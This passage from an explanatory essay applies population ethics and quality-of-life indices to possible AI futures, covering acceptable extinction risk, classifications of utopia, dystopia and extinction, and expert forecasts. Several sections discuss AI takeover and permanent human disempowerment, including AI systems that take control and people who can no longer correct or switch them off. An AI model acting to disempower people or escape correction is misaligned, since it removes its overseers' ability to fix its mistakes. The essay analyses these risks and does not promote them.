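The total view treats the catastrophe as a disaster and extinction as a far greater one. Its best-known difficulty is the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit named in 1984. Eight billion people in Shared abundance have a total of 6.8 billion, but 800 billion people at 0.01 have 8 billion, so the second world counts as better even though lives there are barely worth living. Adhami and colleagues report that, with some technical conditions, three modest assumptions still lead to the total view: a change that benefits some members of a fixed population and harms none is an improvement, inequality is not good in itself, and adding a person who values living does not make the world worse. Twenty-nine philosophers and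 economists jointly argued in 2021 that the repugnant conclusion is not a reason to reject the total view.

The average view avoids that conclusion but has serious problems of its own. It implies that a world improves when people with good but below-average lives disappear. It also implies that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people with decent lives, because the few lower the average less. Anyone who compares societies by a per-person index has adopted something like this view, usually without meaning to.

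On the critical-level view, adding a person makes the world better only if her life exceeds a set level, which is normally higher than the point where life becomes worth living. This blocks the repugnant conclusion, but it makes the results depend heavily on the level chosen. In the example, the larger population is better for any level below about 0.52, and the smaller one is better above that. With the level set at 0.6, today's world would be worse than no world at all, even if everyone in it were glad to be alive.

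Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A catastrophe that kills 7.2 billion people deprives them of a great deal, but if the population falls by the same number because people choose to have fewer children over several generations, nobody has died early and there may be nothing to regret. Such views can condemn extinction by a hostile AI as strongly as any other mass killing, but they give no extra weight to the generations who will never exist. The strictest versions also struggle to explain why bad futures are bad. Large policy choices change which people are born, so the inhabitants of a dystopia could not complain that a different policy would have made them better off, because they would not have existed under it. Some philosophers respond by counting the misery of possible people but not their happiness. Future lives can then only make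 things worse, so apart from the harm to people already alive, extinction begins to look like a benefit.

### Where life stops being worth living

In the table above, a score of 0 on the index marks the point where a life has no value, but people who build an index have no reason to set its lower goalpost there. In the Human Development Index, a health score of 0 means a life expectancy of 20 years, which doesn't imply that such a short life is not worth living.

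In population ethics, the neutral level is the point where a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and it could be anywhere on the scale. Health economists already allow for conditions that people consider worse than being dead. In the standard British values for EQ-5D, a short health questionnaire, full health scores 1, death 0 and the worst possible state −0.594.

Suppose the neutral level on the invented index is 0.3. A society that scores 0.2 on all four dimensions then has a value of −0.1 per person, so on the total view it is worse than extinction, and it gets worse as it grows or lasts longer. Sittler makes the same point about his sum, in which *Q* can be negative, for example under a repressive world government that nobody can ever remove. Raising *P*, the chance of survival, then lowers the expected value of the future. He complains that the term "existential risk"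 obscures this because it covers a low *P*, a low *N* and a low or negative *Q*, which may call for different policies.

Comfort without freedom scores 0.64 by the arithmetic mean and 0.40 by the geometric mean, both above a neutral level of 0.3, but 0.05 by the minimum. Using the minimum implies that these healthy and comfortable people would be better off not existing, though few of them would agree. So a formula that works well for ranking inhabited societies can be a poor guide to whether life in them is worth living.

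### How the scale decides the acceptable risk

The neutral level matters most when people have to choose between a safe course and a gamble. Imagine a choice between keeping today's world and developing an AI that will lead either to Shared abundance or to extinction. If *S* is the value of Shared abundance, *T* the value of today's world and *E* the value of extinction, the gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of extinction is below

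$$r^{*} = \frac{S - T}{S - E}$$

| How the builder scores the outcomes | Today's world | Shared abundance | Extinction | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0 | 35% |
| Arithmetic mean, with lives below 0.3 not worth living | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 55% |
| Product of the four scores | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0 | 83% |
| Arithmetic mean, with extinction bad in itself | 0.55 | 0.85 | −1 | 16% |

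All four rows rank Shared abundance above today's world and today's world above extinction, but the acceptable risk ranges from about one in six to more than four in five. Raising the neutral level increases the acceptable risk because it lowers the value assigned to today's lives. Using the product raises the acceptable risk further because today's world then has less than a fifth of the value of Shared abundance. The last row is for someone who thinks extinction is worse than a mere absence of lives, perhaps because it would end every language, tradition and unfinished project.

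Concern for future generations doesn't lower these figures if the choice is between today's world forever and Shared abundance forever, because more people and more centuries multiply both sides equally. It does lower them if humanity can wait and still reach the better future. Suppose humanity could get to Shared abundance safely after another hundred years, and would last a thousand years either way. Waiting then reduces the total by 0.3 a year for a century, or 30 out of a possible 850, so with extinction at 0 the highest acceptable risk is 3.5% instead of 35%. If humanity would last ten thousand years, the limit is 0.35%.

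Quality-of-life indices are built to rank inhabited societies, and a ranking doesn't determine which risks of extinction are acceptable. Moorhouse and MacAskill's method of valuing futures by gambles doesn't determine this either, because it starts from a judgement about which gambles are worth taking.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones makes the judgement explicit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, sets the value of death at zero and the value of a year of life at

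$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where *c* is consumption. The number *γ* sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and if *γ* is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*. The constant *ū* sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chooses it so that a year of life in the United States is worth six years of consumption, or about $250,000, in line with what people accept for taking small risks of death.

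In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, it is best to run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If *γ* is 2, the best period shrinks to four and a half years and the total risk to 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best not to run the AI at all with either utility function. Jones calls these risk figures completely made up and uses them only to show how the answer changes.

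*γ* matters so much because utility has a ceiling when *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 2 and today's consumption as the unit, the formula becomes *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*. Life today is worth 6, and life with infinite consumption is worth 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of life by only a sixth, which is too little to justify much risk of losing all 6.

A second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

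| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does once *γ* is 2 or more. The ceiling does not apply to extra years of life, which count in the same units as the years extinction would take away. Jones finds that discounting the future less can push the acceptable risk above 90% when the death rate is halved. This is because his measure adds up everybody's well-being, and a population with the same birth rate and longer lives keeps growing relative to one with shorter lives. Someone with an average or person-affecting view need not count those additional people as a benefit.

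In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would give up a great deal to avoid even a small risk. They agree that an upper limit on utility is decisive, and their result reverses only if utility can grow without limit.

Both the ceiling and the zero come from assumptions about consumption. Jones's model has no scores for purpose or freedom, so Comfort without freedom would count as a complete success. If developing AI could lead to that outcome, his limits are too high. They may also be too high because, as Jones mentions, his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and many people think the second is worse.

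In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He gets a rough lower bound of 1.8% of GDP a year by multiplying three quantities: the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending (0.01), the risk itself (1%), and the value of the remaining life of a 40-year-old (180 years of consumption). In his full model, the baseline answer is 15.8%, and the average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Stanford GSB (2026) reports his minimum of 1% of GDP as more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

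These calculations place no value on future generations, so they don't depend on the dispute between total and person-affecting views. That makes them more robust than the limits on acceptable risk, although they still rest on a guess about how well the spending would work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back growth until people have automated nearly all of them, while a single weak point, such as a virology lab with poor computer security, may be enough for a disaster. The dangers could therefore arrive before most of the wealth.

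### Bostrom on people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting approach and counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it arrives safely, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises people's quality-adjusted life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

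$$1 - \frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the annual death rates before and after, and *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. With no change in quality, the limit is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

A quality-of-life index would supply the *q*s. With extinction at 0, Shared abundance is about 1.5 times as good as today's world, and with a neutral level of 0.3 it is 2.2 times as good. If people gain 20 years, the limit is 57% in the first case and 70% in the second. If they live for 1,400 years, it is about 98% in both cases, because the extra centuries matter far more than the difference in quality.

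*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds complications that can make the best launch date depend on the quality of life afterwards. In one case, the risk of catastrophe is 50% and cannot be reduced, and future years are discounted at 3% a year. It is best never to launch if life afterwards would be no better than now, but best to launch immediately if it would be twice as good. When safety research can reduce the risk, a delay is often worthwhile. If the risk falls by 10% a year and future years are not discounted, the best delay is about eight months for an initial risk of 20% and more than nine years for 50%. Bostrom concludes that, under many assumptions, people should develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

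Bostrom's limits are higher than Jones's mainly because he assumes a much greater gain in lifespan. If lifespans only doubled, with no discounting and no change in quality, his formula would give 50%, as Jones's does for a doubling without discounting. Bostrom grants that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now. When he gives later years less value than earlier ones, the recommended delays get somewhat longer. All his quality weights are positive, so in his model a successful launch can never lead to lives worse than death.

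In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects to counting only people alive today, which he finds surprising from a philosopher known for defending the importance of future generations. He also argues that the model reduces people's interests to their own well-being. Many people want humanity to continue after their death, and he doubts that they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but the objection is serious because it works within the person-affecting approach. If a woman alive today cares whether her great-grandchildren will exist, extinction frustrates a preference that the calculation leaves out. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, however good the expected result.

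On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed and ignore its restrictions. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately.

### Animals and digital minds

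All these calculations count only humans. Sittler's *N* includes every morally relevant being, and counting the others as well can reverse the conclusion.

With a neutral level of 0.3, the lives of the 8 billion people in today's world have a total value of 8 billion × 0.25, or 2 billion. Suppose there are also 30 billion farm animals whose lives each score 0.1 on the same scale. If an animal's welfare counts a tenth as much as a human's, the animals subtract 0.6 billion. If it counts a third as much, they subtract 2 billion, and today's world is worth no more than an empty one.

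This changes the gamble described earlier, even though the human scores stay the same. Suppose people in Shared abundance have stopped farming animals, so their total is 4.4 billion. If animals are weighted at a tenth, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 55% to 68%, because there is less good in the present world to lose. If they are weighted at a third, any chance of success justifies the gamble, however high the risk. But if people in Shared abundance use their wealth to eat three times as much meat, the total with animals at a third is −1.6 billion, and becoming rich would have made the world worse.

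Digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences of their own, could have an even greater effect. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and Bostrom leaves the question out of his model. Suppose 100 billion digital workers produce the wealth in Shared abundance. If their lives score 0.25, they subtract 5 billion from the human total of 4.4 billion, and the society's total falls below zero. If their lives score 0.35, they add 5 billion and more than double the total. The 0.1 difference between these scores changes the total by 10 billion, which is more than the entire human contribution, and we may be unable to measure the experiences it depends on.

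The same 100 billion minds could also outlive humanity. If they lived on at 0.35, their total of 5 billion would exceed the 4.4 billion for humans in Shared abundance, so human extinction would be an improvement on the total view. On a person-affecting view, it would still be a catastrophe for the people who died, and those who value human life or culture for its own sake would reject the comparison.

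A digital mind could run in a thousand identical copies, or a thousand times faster than a human brain, and it isn't clear whether either should count as a thousand lives. If each copy counts as a life, then on the total view whoever controls the computers could raise the score almost without limit by making more copies. MacAskill's saturation view would reduce this effect, since near-duplicates add less and less value. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that some digital minds might also get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, in which case the total view would favour giving them nearly everything.

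Leaving animals and digital minds out of an index gives them a weight of zero, which is as much a judgement as any other weight. It would be more informative to publish the human result first and then state how many other beings there would be, how well they would have to live, and how much each would have to count for the ranking to change.

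## Sorting futures into utopia, dystopia and extinction

People who argue about AI usually speak of utopia, dystopia or extinction rather than scores on each dimension. Turning the scores into one of these categories requires a rule. Two index builders who agree on every score can still put the same future in different categories if they use different rules.

### Three ways to draw the lines

The simplest rule sets cut-offs on the total. For example, a future might count as a utopia if its arithmetic mean is at least 0.8 and a dystopia if the mean is below 0.6. Shared abundance (0.85) is a utopia, Plenty without purpose (0.75) and Comfort without freedom (0.64) fall in between, and today's world (0.55) is a dystopia. Moving the lower cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off high enough to make Comfort without freedom a dystopia also makes today's world one. The geometric mean works better,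 since a cut-off of 0.5 makes only Comfort without freedom a dystopia. But Plenty without purpose scores 0.63 on this measure, and any cut-off that makes it a dystopia also makes today's world one.

An index builder can instead call a society dystopian if it falls below the floor on any dimension, which fits the definition of dystopia used here. As with any floor, a tiny difference in one score can decide whether a society counts as dystopian.

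A method called ELECTRE TRI is more forgiving near the line. Wei Yu and Bernard Roy developed it in Paris in the early 1990s for sorting options into ordered categories. The builder marks the line between two categories with a boundary profile, which is a set of scores with one entry per dimension. In a simplified form, a society with scores *s<sub>j</sub>* reaches a profile with entries *b<sub>j</sub>* if

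$$\sum_{j:\, s_j \ge b_j} w_j \ge \lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad b_j - s_j \le v \ \text{ for every } j$$

The left-hand condition requires the society to match the profile on dimensions whose weights add up to at least λ. The right-hand condition is a veto that applies if the society misses the profile by more than *v* on any dimension.

This example uses equal weights, λ = 0.75 and *v* = 0.2. The utopia profile is 0.7 on every dimension. The lower profile is 0.3 on every dimension, and a society that fails to reach it under the same rule is a dystopia. Shared abundance easily reaches the utopia profile. Plenty without purpose matches that profile on three dimensions, but its purpose score is 0.5 too low, so the veto applies. The same score is only 0.1 below the lower profile, which is too little for a veto, so the society falls in the middle category. Comfort without freedom misses the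 lower profile by 0.25, which is more than *v*, so it is a dystopia. A society that scored 0.2 on both purpose and freedom would also be a dystopia, however rich and healthy its people were, because it would match the lower profile on only half of the weight, and λ requires 0.75.

ELECTRE TRI also has an optimistic version, which starts at the bottom and moves a society up until it meets a profile that is clearly better. In the invented example, this version classifies both flawed futures as utopias. The utopia profile beats Comfort without freedom only on purpose and freedom, which together have half the weight, so it is not clearly better. The pessimistic version is better for detecting dystopias.

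### Four questions in order

None of these rules covers extinction, which has no scores, and none separates a bad situation that people can still change from one they can't. A builder can cover both by asking four questions in a fixed order:

1. Are people alive? If not, the future is an extinction.
2. Does any vital dimension fall below its floor? If none does, go to question 4.
3. Can people still reverse the situation? If they can, the society is in a crisis. If they can't, it is a dystopia.
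4. Are all the dimensions high? If they are, the society is a utopia. Otherwise it is a middling future, like today's world.

The table applies the procedure to the invented example. It treats all four dimensions as vital, counts 0.7 or more as high, and assumes for now that people can't reverse the low scores.

| Case | Lowest score | With a floor of 0.3 | With a floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
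| Today's world | 0.5 | Middling | Middling |
| Shared abundance | 0.8 | Utopia | Utopia |
| Plenty without purpose | 0.2 | Dystopia | Middling |
| Comfort without freedom | 0.05 | Dystopia | Dystopia |
| Extinction | None | Extinction | Extinction |

The floors can differ between dimensions. A builder who thinks people can live tolerable lives without much purpose could set the floor for purpose at 0.15 and keep 0.3 for health and freedom, or could take purpose off the list of vital dimensions. But if that list is long, nearly every future will fail question 2, which makes the procedure useless. If each vital dimension has an independent 10% chance of falling below its floor, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four dimensions and 65% with ten.

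Question 3 can change the result for Plenty without purpose. Its people score 0.9 on freedom, so they could change their schools, laws or use of machines. If that would restore a sense of purpose, the society is in a crisis even with the higher floor. But if purpose has disappeared because machines do everything better, people could recover it only by giving up technology that keeps them rich and healthy, and most might refuse. The people in Comfort without freedom don't have this choice, because almost nothing they want affects how their society works.

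Since the scores are forecasts, a category should come with a probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the purpose score in Plenty without purpose is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. The chance that the score falls below the floor is two thirds if the floor is 0.3, and one sixth if it is 0.15.

### How existing classifications differ

Writers on AI and existential risk have proposed several classifications of futures, most with very different dimensions from a quality-of-life index. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies catastrophes by what happens to humanity's potential. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop beyond present-day humanity. In a "shriek", they develop further but achieve only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things that made it valuable.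 Daily quality of life is not directly a criterion, so Shared abundance could be a crunch if it stayed the same forever.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord separates extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He sorts dystopias into three kinds by who wants them. In the first, nobody does, but people can't coordinate to escape. In the second, a small group wants the dystopia and forces it on the rest. In the third, most people want it because they are mistaken about what is good. A society of the third kind could score very well on an index based on satisfaction, so people's reports alone aren't enough to apply Ord's classification.

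The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible aftermaths of AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). He compares them in a table with columns for whether superintelligence exists, whether humans exist, are in control, are safe and are happy, and whether anything is conscious. His "benevolent dictator" scenario, in which an AI runs society for people's benefit, resembles comfort without freedom. Tegmark presents the columns as a dashboard, without adding them up, and leaves readers to decide which aftermath they want.

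Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 34 futures on two dimensions, how much control humans keep and how well they fare. Most involve giving up control, but that reflects which scenarios Globaia chose to include and isn't evidence of how likely they are. A future of comfort without freedom would be near the low end for control and fairly high for well-being. A future of plenty without purpose would be hard to place, because its problem concerns neither control nor comfort.

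*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a society by its biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Civilisational capacity means the ability to preserve or rebuild the organisation, technology and institutions that a viable future needs. The paper doesn't put the three on a common scale or average them, so a large and healthy population can't offset a permanent loss of agency. Happiness and purpose aren't among the three, so a society with plenty but no purpose wouldn't count as a catastrophe.

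| Classification | Criteria | Comfort without freedom, if permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Survival and the share of humanity's potential that people achieve | Probably a shriek |
| Ord, 2020 | Survival, civilisation and whether people can escape | Unrecoverable dystopia, if it destroys most of humanity's potential |
| Tegmark, 2017 | Six separate questions | Close to "benevolent dictator", with no overall verdict |
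| Globaia | Human control and well-being | Little control and fairly high well-being |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Survival, civilisational capacity and agency | Permanent disempowerment, if it curtails humanity's potential |

Survival alone is a poor way to group futures. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list compiled on an online forum, has one group for futures in which we survive AGI as "very different humans". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The group includes futures in which trillions of simulated people live in paradise, futures in which an AI keeps people in constant passive bliss, and futures in which an AI enslaves them. Any index with a floor on freedom or health would separate these futures.

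It can even be unclear whether humanity has survived. The same group contains a future in which humanlike AIs gradually replace the original humans, and most people feel good about it. Tegmark has a similar scenario called "descendants", but his table lists humans as no longer existing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats biological extinction as existential on the assumption that humanity's prospects end with *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who thinks AI descendants could carry on humanity's future would have to change that assumption. In the four-question procedure, they would have to decide whether "people" in question 1 includes the descendants.

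Some scenario builders classify futures by their causes instead. For its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose nine yes-or-no factors, including whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether developers can reliably make AI systems share their goals, and whether the major powers have signed a binding safety agreement. The team discarded those of the 512 possible combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical scenarios. Classifying futures this way helps policymakers see which decisions matter, but the causes don't determine how people fare. If AI systems share their developer's goals and that developer is far ahead of its rivals, the outcome could be Shared abundance or Comfort without freedom, depending largely on what the developer wants.

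### Is a comfortable humanity without control a catastrophe?

The classifications differ most on people who live well but no longer influence the course of civilisation. In a small online poll, 21 people chose the mildest scenario that they would still call "doom", and about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. At most a dozen also estimated probabilities, with medians of 15% for an AI catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. The probability of doom could therefore be about 15% or roughly double that, depending only on the definition. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent anyone else, but even these people, who discuss AI risk with each other, use the word differently.

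One argument against calling disempowerment doom is that AI systems that had taken control might still cure diseases, end poverty and stop factory farming. Another is that most individuals already have almost no influence over civilisation. A farmer in Bihar who can't affect AI policy today may lose little that she would notice if nobody else could affect it either.

The main argument for the opposite view is that people could no longer correct an AI's mistakes. If an AI system is seriously wrong about what is good for people, or about how to use the resources of other star systems, a humanity without influence has to live with the result. The farmer may have little power herself, but she benefits from living in a world where some human institutions can still notice a mistake and change course. People who think common-sense utopias fall far short of the best future will consider the loss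 of this ability enormous, while those who think such a society is nearly ideal will consider it small, unless the AI's decisions make life worse.

Part of the disagreement is about facts. One participant in the poll argued that comfortable disempowerment would not last, because people who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Another thought it unlikely that an AI would have so little kindness towards the species that created it, given how little it would have to give up to spare the Earth. If the first participant is right, Comfort without freedom is an early stage of extinction, and its high scores for health and abundance don't affect its final category. If the second is right, those scores could last for millions of years, and people have to decide how bad the loss of control is in itself.

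It also matters which humans have control. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. *60+ Possible Futures* lists a similar future, in which a world government records every keystroke and conversation to prevent AGI, and groups it with one where humanity becomes wise enough to do without AGI. In both surveillance states, humans control the machines, but nearly everyone is unfree. A classification based on control by the human species would rate these futures as acceptable, but they would score very low on freedom in the invented example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its 0-to-1 measure of agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

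The paper also distinguishes losing agency from delegating decisions. To keep meaningful agency, people need institutions through which they can challenge decisions, change the systems' objectives and take back authority, but they don't have to supervise every action or understand every system. A society that lets AI run its hospitals and power grids could therefore still score well on freedom if people could replace the systems and sometimes did.

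An index builder who accepts this distinction doesn't have to call every loss of influence a catastrophe. She can make influence a vital dimension with its own floor, then use question 3 to separate temporary dependence from permanent disempowerment. She could also report disempowerment as a separate category, so that readers who disagree about how bad it is could add it to the dystopias or leave it out.

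### What a single date leaves out

Most indices describe a society at one moment, but the procedure depends on facts that no such description contains, the most important being whether losses are permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the same losses can be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. A society that hasn't recovered by a given date might still recover later, so anyone who claims that its losses are permanent has to explain why no realistic path to recovery remains.

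A yes-or-no answer is therefore usually too simple for question 3. A forecaster could instead estimate the chance that people escape in any given century. If it is 10%, they have a 35% chance of still being trapped after a thousand years, compared with 90% if it is 1%. Comfort without freedom is a catastrophe in both cases, but a 10% chance of escape may make it closer to a long dark age, and a 1% chance closer to a final outcome. Anyone sorting futures must decide how small the chance of escape has to be before a crisis counts as a dystopia.

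Evidence for such an estimate would come from how the society works, such as whether voters can still change a policy that AI systems recommend or whether engineers can replace a system without causing a disaster. These abilities are harder to observe than health or income. A government may also wrongly believe it could switch off an AI system and discover the mistake only when it tries.

Permanence can be a fault in good futures too. *60+ Possible Futures* includes an AI that optimises for the values people held in 2027, spreads them across the universe and can't be stopped when people later realise how mistaken those values were. If an index takes its weights from people in 2027, this future could score close to 1 on every dimension. The error would show up only if the index used later people's weights or separately scored the ability to change course.

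The procedure also leaves out how a society reached its scores. Two societies could both have the scores of Shared abundance in 2100, even if one got there peacefully and the other got there after a dictator killed all opponents. The procedure classifies both as utopias. That may be correct for life in 2100, but a person choosing between policies today is choosing the whole path, including the deaths. The direction of change also matters. A freedom score of 0.5 is middling, but if it falls by 0.02 a year, it will reach a floor of 0.3 in ten years, and by then people may have lost the means to stop the decline.

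A third problem is that averages can be high even when some people's lives are terrible. Suppose 90% of the population live as people do in Shared abundance, and the other 10% score 0.05 on every dimension. The averages are 0.815 for abundance and health and 0.725 for purpose and freedom. All four are above 0.7, so the procedure classifies this world as a utopia. If its population were 8 billion, 800 million people would be living in conditions near the bottom of the scale.

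The obvious correction is to ask questions 2 and 3 about people instead of averages, for example by estimating how many people live below a floor and can't get out. Then somebody has to choose how many are too many. If one is too many, every world with billions of people will be a dystopia. If the limit is 1%, a utopia of 8 billion people could contain 80 million in misery. It may be more honest to describe such a world as a utopia for most of its people and a dystopia for the rest. Many people would also consider the suffering worse if the comfort of the majority depended on it, as it does in a slave society, and a count of the people below the floor wouldn't show whether it did.

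### What forecasters expect

Few forecasts use categories as specific as these. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents consider machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and divide their probability among five long-run effects ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of the latter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used the same scale and gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of an extremely good effect.

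| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't add up to 100%. The medians also don't show how divided individual researchers are. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

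The five steps measure how good the outcome is overall, so respondents have to weigh its good and bad parts themselves. If two researchers both expected Comfort without freedom, one could answer "on balance good" because people are rich and healthy, while the other could answer "extremely bad" because people have lost control.

AI Impacts also asks directly about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports the newest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented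 because these companies now publish less.

News reports often omit the part of the question about permanent disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from early 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A respondent worried only about disempowerment would have contributed to that figure. The newest survey suggests that many are at least as worried about dystopian outcomes as about losing control of AI. Between 69% and 72% had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and a similar share said the same about growing inequality. For a powerful AI with badly set goals, the figure was 46%. However, these answers measure concern over the next thirty years, and a person can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely.

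Forecasts of extinction alone are usually lower. Globaia cites a 2022 tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on earlier questions, put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Subtracting these figures from the survey's 10% would not give the chance of disempowerment, because the groups are different and the survey question has no date.

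Adding up forecasts for separate outcomes can also overstate the total risk, because the outcomes may overlap. Suppose someone gives 4% to extinction, 3% to irreversible collapse and 8% to permanent disempowerment. The chance of at least one is 8% if the three overlap as much as possible, 14.3% if they are independent and 15% if they never overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against assuming independence, and a collapse could well take away people's influence too.

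The Forecasting Research Institute has also used a measure closer to a quality-of-life index. In a 2024 project on why people disagree about AI risk, it asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low average life satisfaction. The sceptics and the worried forecasters disagreed much less about these outcomes than about existential catastrophe by 2100. Their disagreement was partly about speed and severity, which a single question about doom would have hidden. But a satisfaction threshold would probably miss Comfort without freedom, where people may be content.

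*Five years after AGI, how happy will people be?* (will_aldred, 2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses a happiness score instead of a category. On 9 November 2025, 47 forecasters estimated a score of 5.18. If this is an average on the usual scale from 0 to 10, it is close to recent world averages and suggests little change. Yet forecasters on related questions expected energy use of 422,000 terawatt-hours, more than double today's, and gave widely available radical life extension a 65% chance. Forecasters may think that people will adapt or change how they use the scale, or that other parts of life will get worse. Like any average, the score also leaves out the chance of extinction.

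A forecaster could cover all the categories by estimating a probability for each of the four questions. In an invented example, she gives a 95% chance that people are alive in 2150. If they are, she gives a 30% chance that some vital dimension is below its floor, and if one is, a 40% chance that people can't reverse the shortfall. If no vital dimension is below its floor, she gives a 25% chance that all dimensions are high. Multiplying along each branch gives 5% for extinction, 11.4% for dystopia, 17.1% for a crisis, 16.6% for utopia and 49.9% for a middling future. Someone who doesn't consider freedom vital might lower the 30% to 10%. If the other estimates stay the same, the chance of dystopia falls to 3.8%, even though both forecasters may expect the same events.

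## Using an index to steer AI

People can use an index to judge where AI might lead, and also to decide which AI systems to build and how to run them. The most complete proposal of this kind, from Ruan and colleagues, would make flourishing a main measure of an AI system's success, alongside capability, safety and financial return.

### Flourishing Metrics and Return on Flourishing

Their framework, Flourishing Metrics, has six dimensions:

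- physical well-being, meaning health and the conditions for keeping it
- emotional well-being, including life satisfaction, mood and resilience
- financial well-being, meaning that people can meet their needs and withstand shocks
- relational well-being, meaning supportive relationships and a place in a community
- spiritual well-being, which covers meaning, purpose and hope, religious or not
- planetary well-being, meaning ecosystems that can go on sustaining life

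Each dimension combines survey answers with other data. To measure relational well-being, for example, a company or government could ask people about loneliness and also count how many of them volunteer. Ruan and colleagues add the other data because surveys are too slow and expensive for organisations that are adopting AI quickly. They acknowledge that this data can be ambiguous. For example, more people may use a counselling service because distress is growing or because the service has become easier to reach.

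Total flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six scores:

$$F = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \omega_j\, s_j$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the score on dimension *j* and *ω<sub>j</sub>* is that dimension's weight. The weights add up to 1. Ruan and colleagues also write *F* as a weighted sum over people, so that worse-off people can count for more. Both formulas use *ω*, but weighting dimensions and weighting people are separate decisions.

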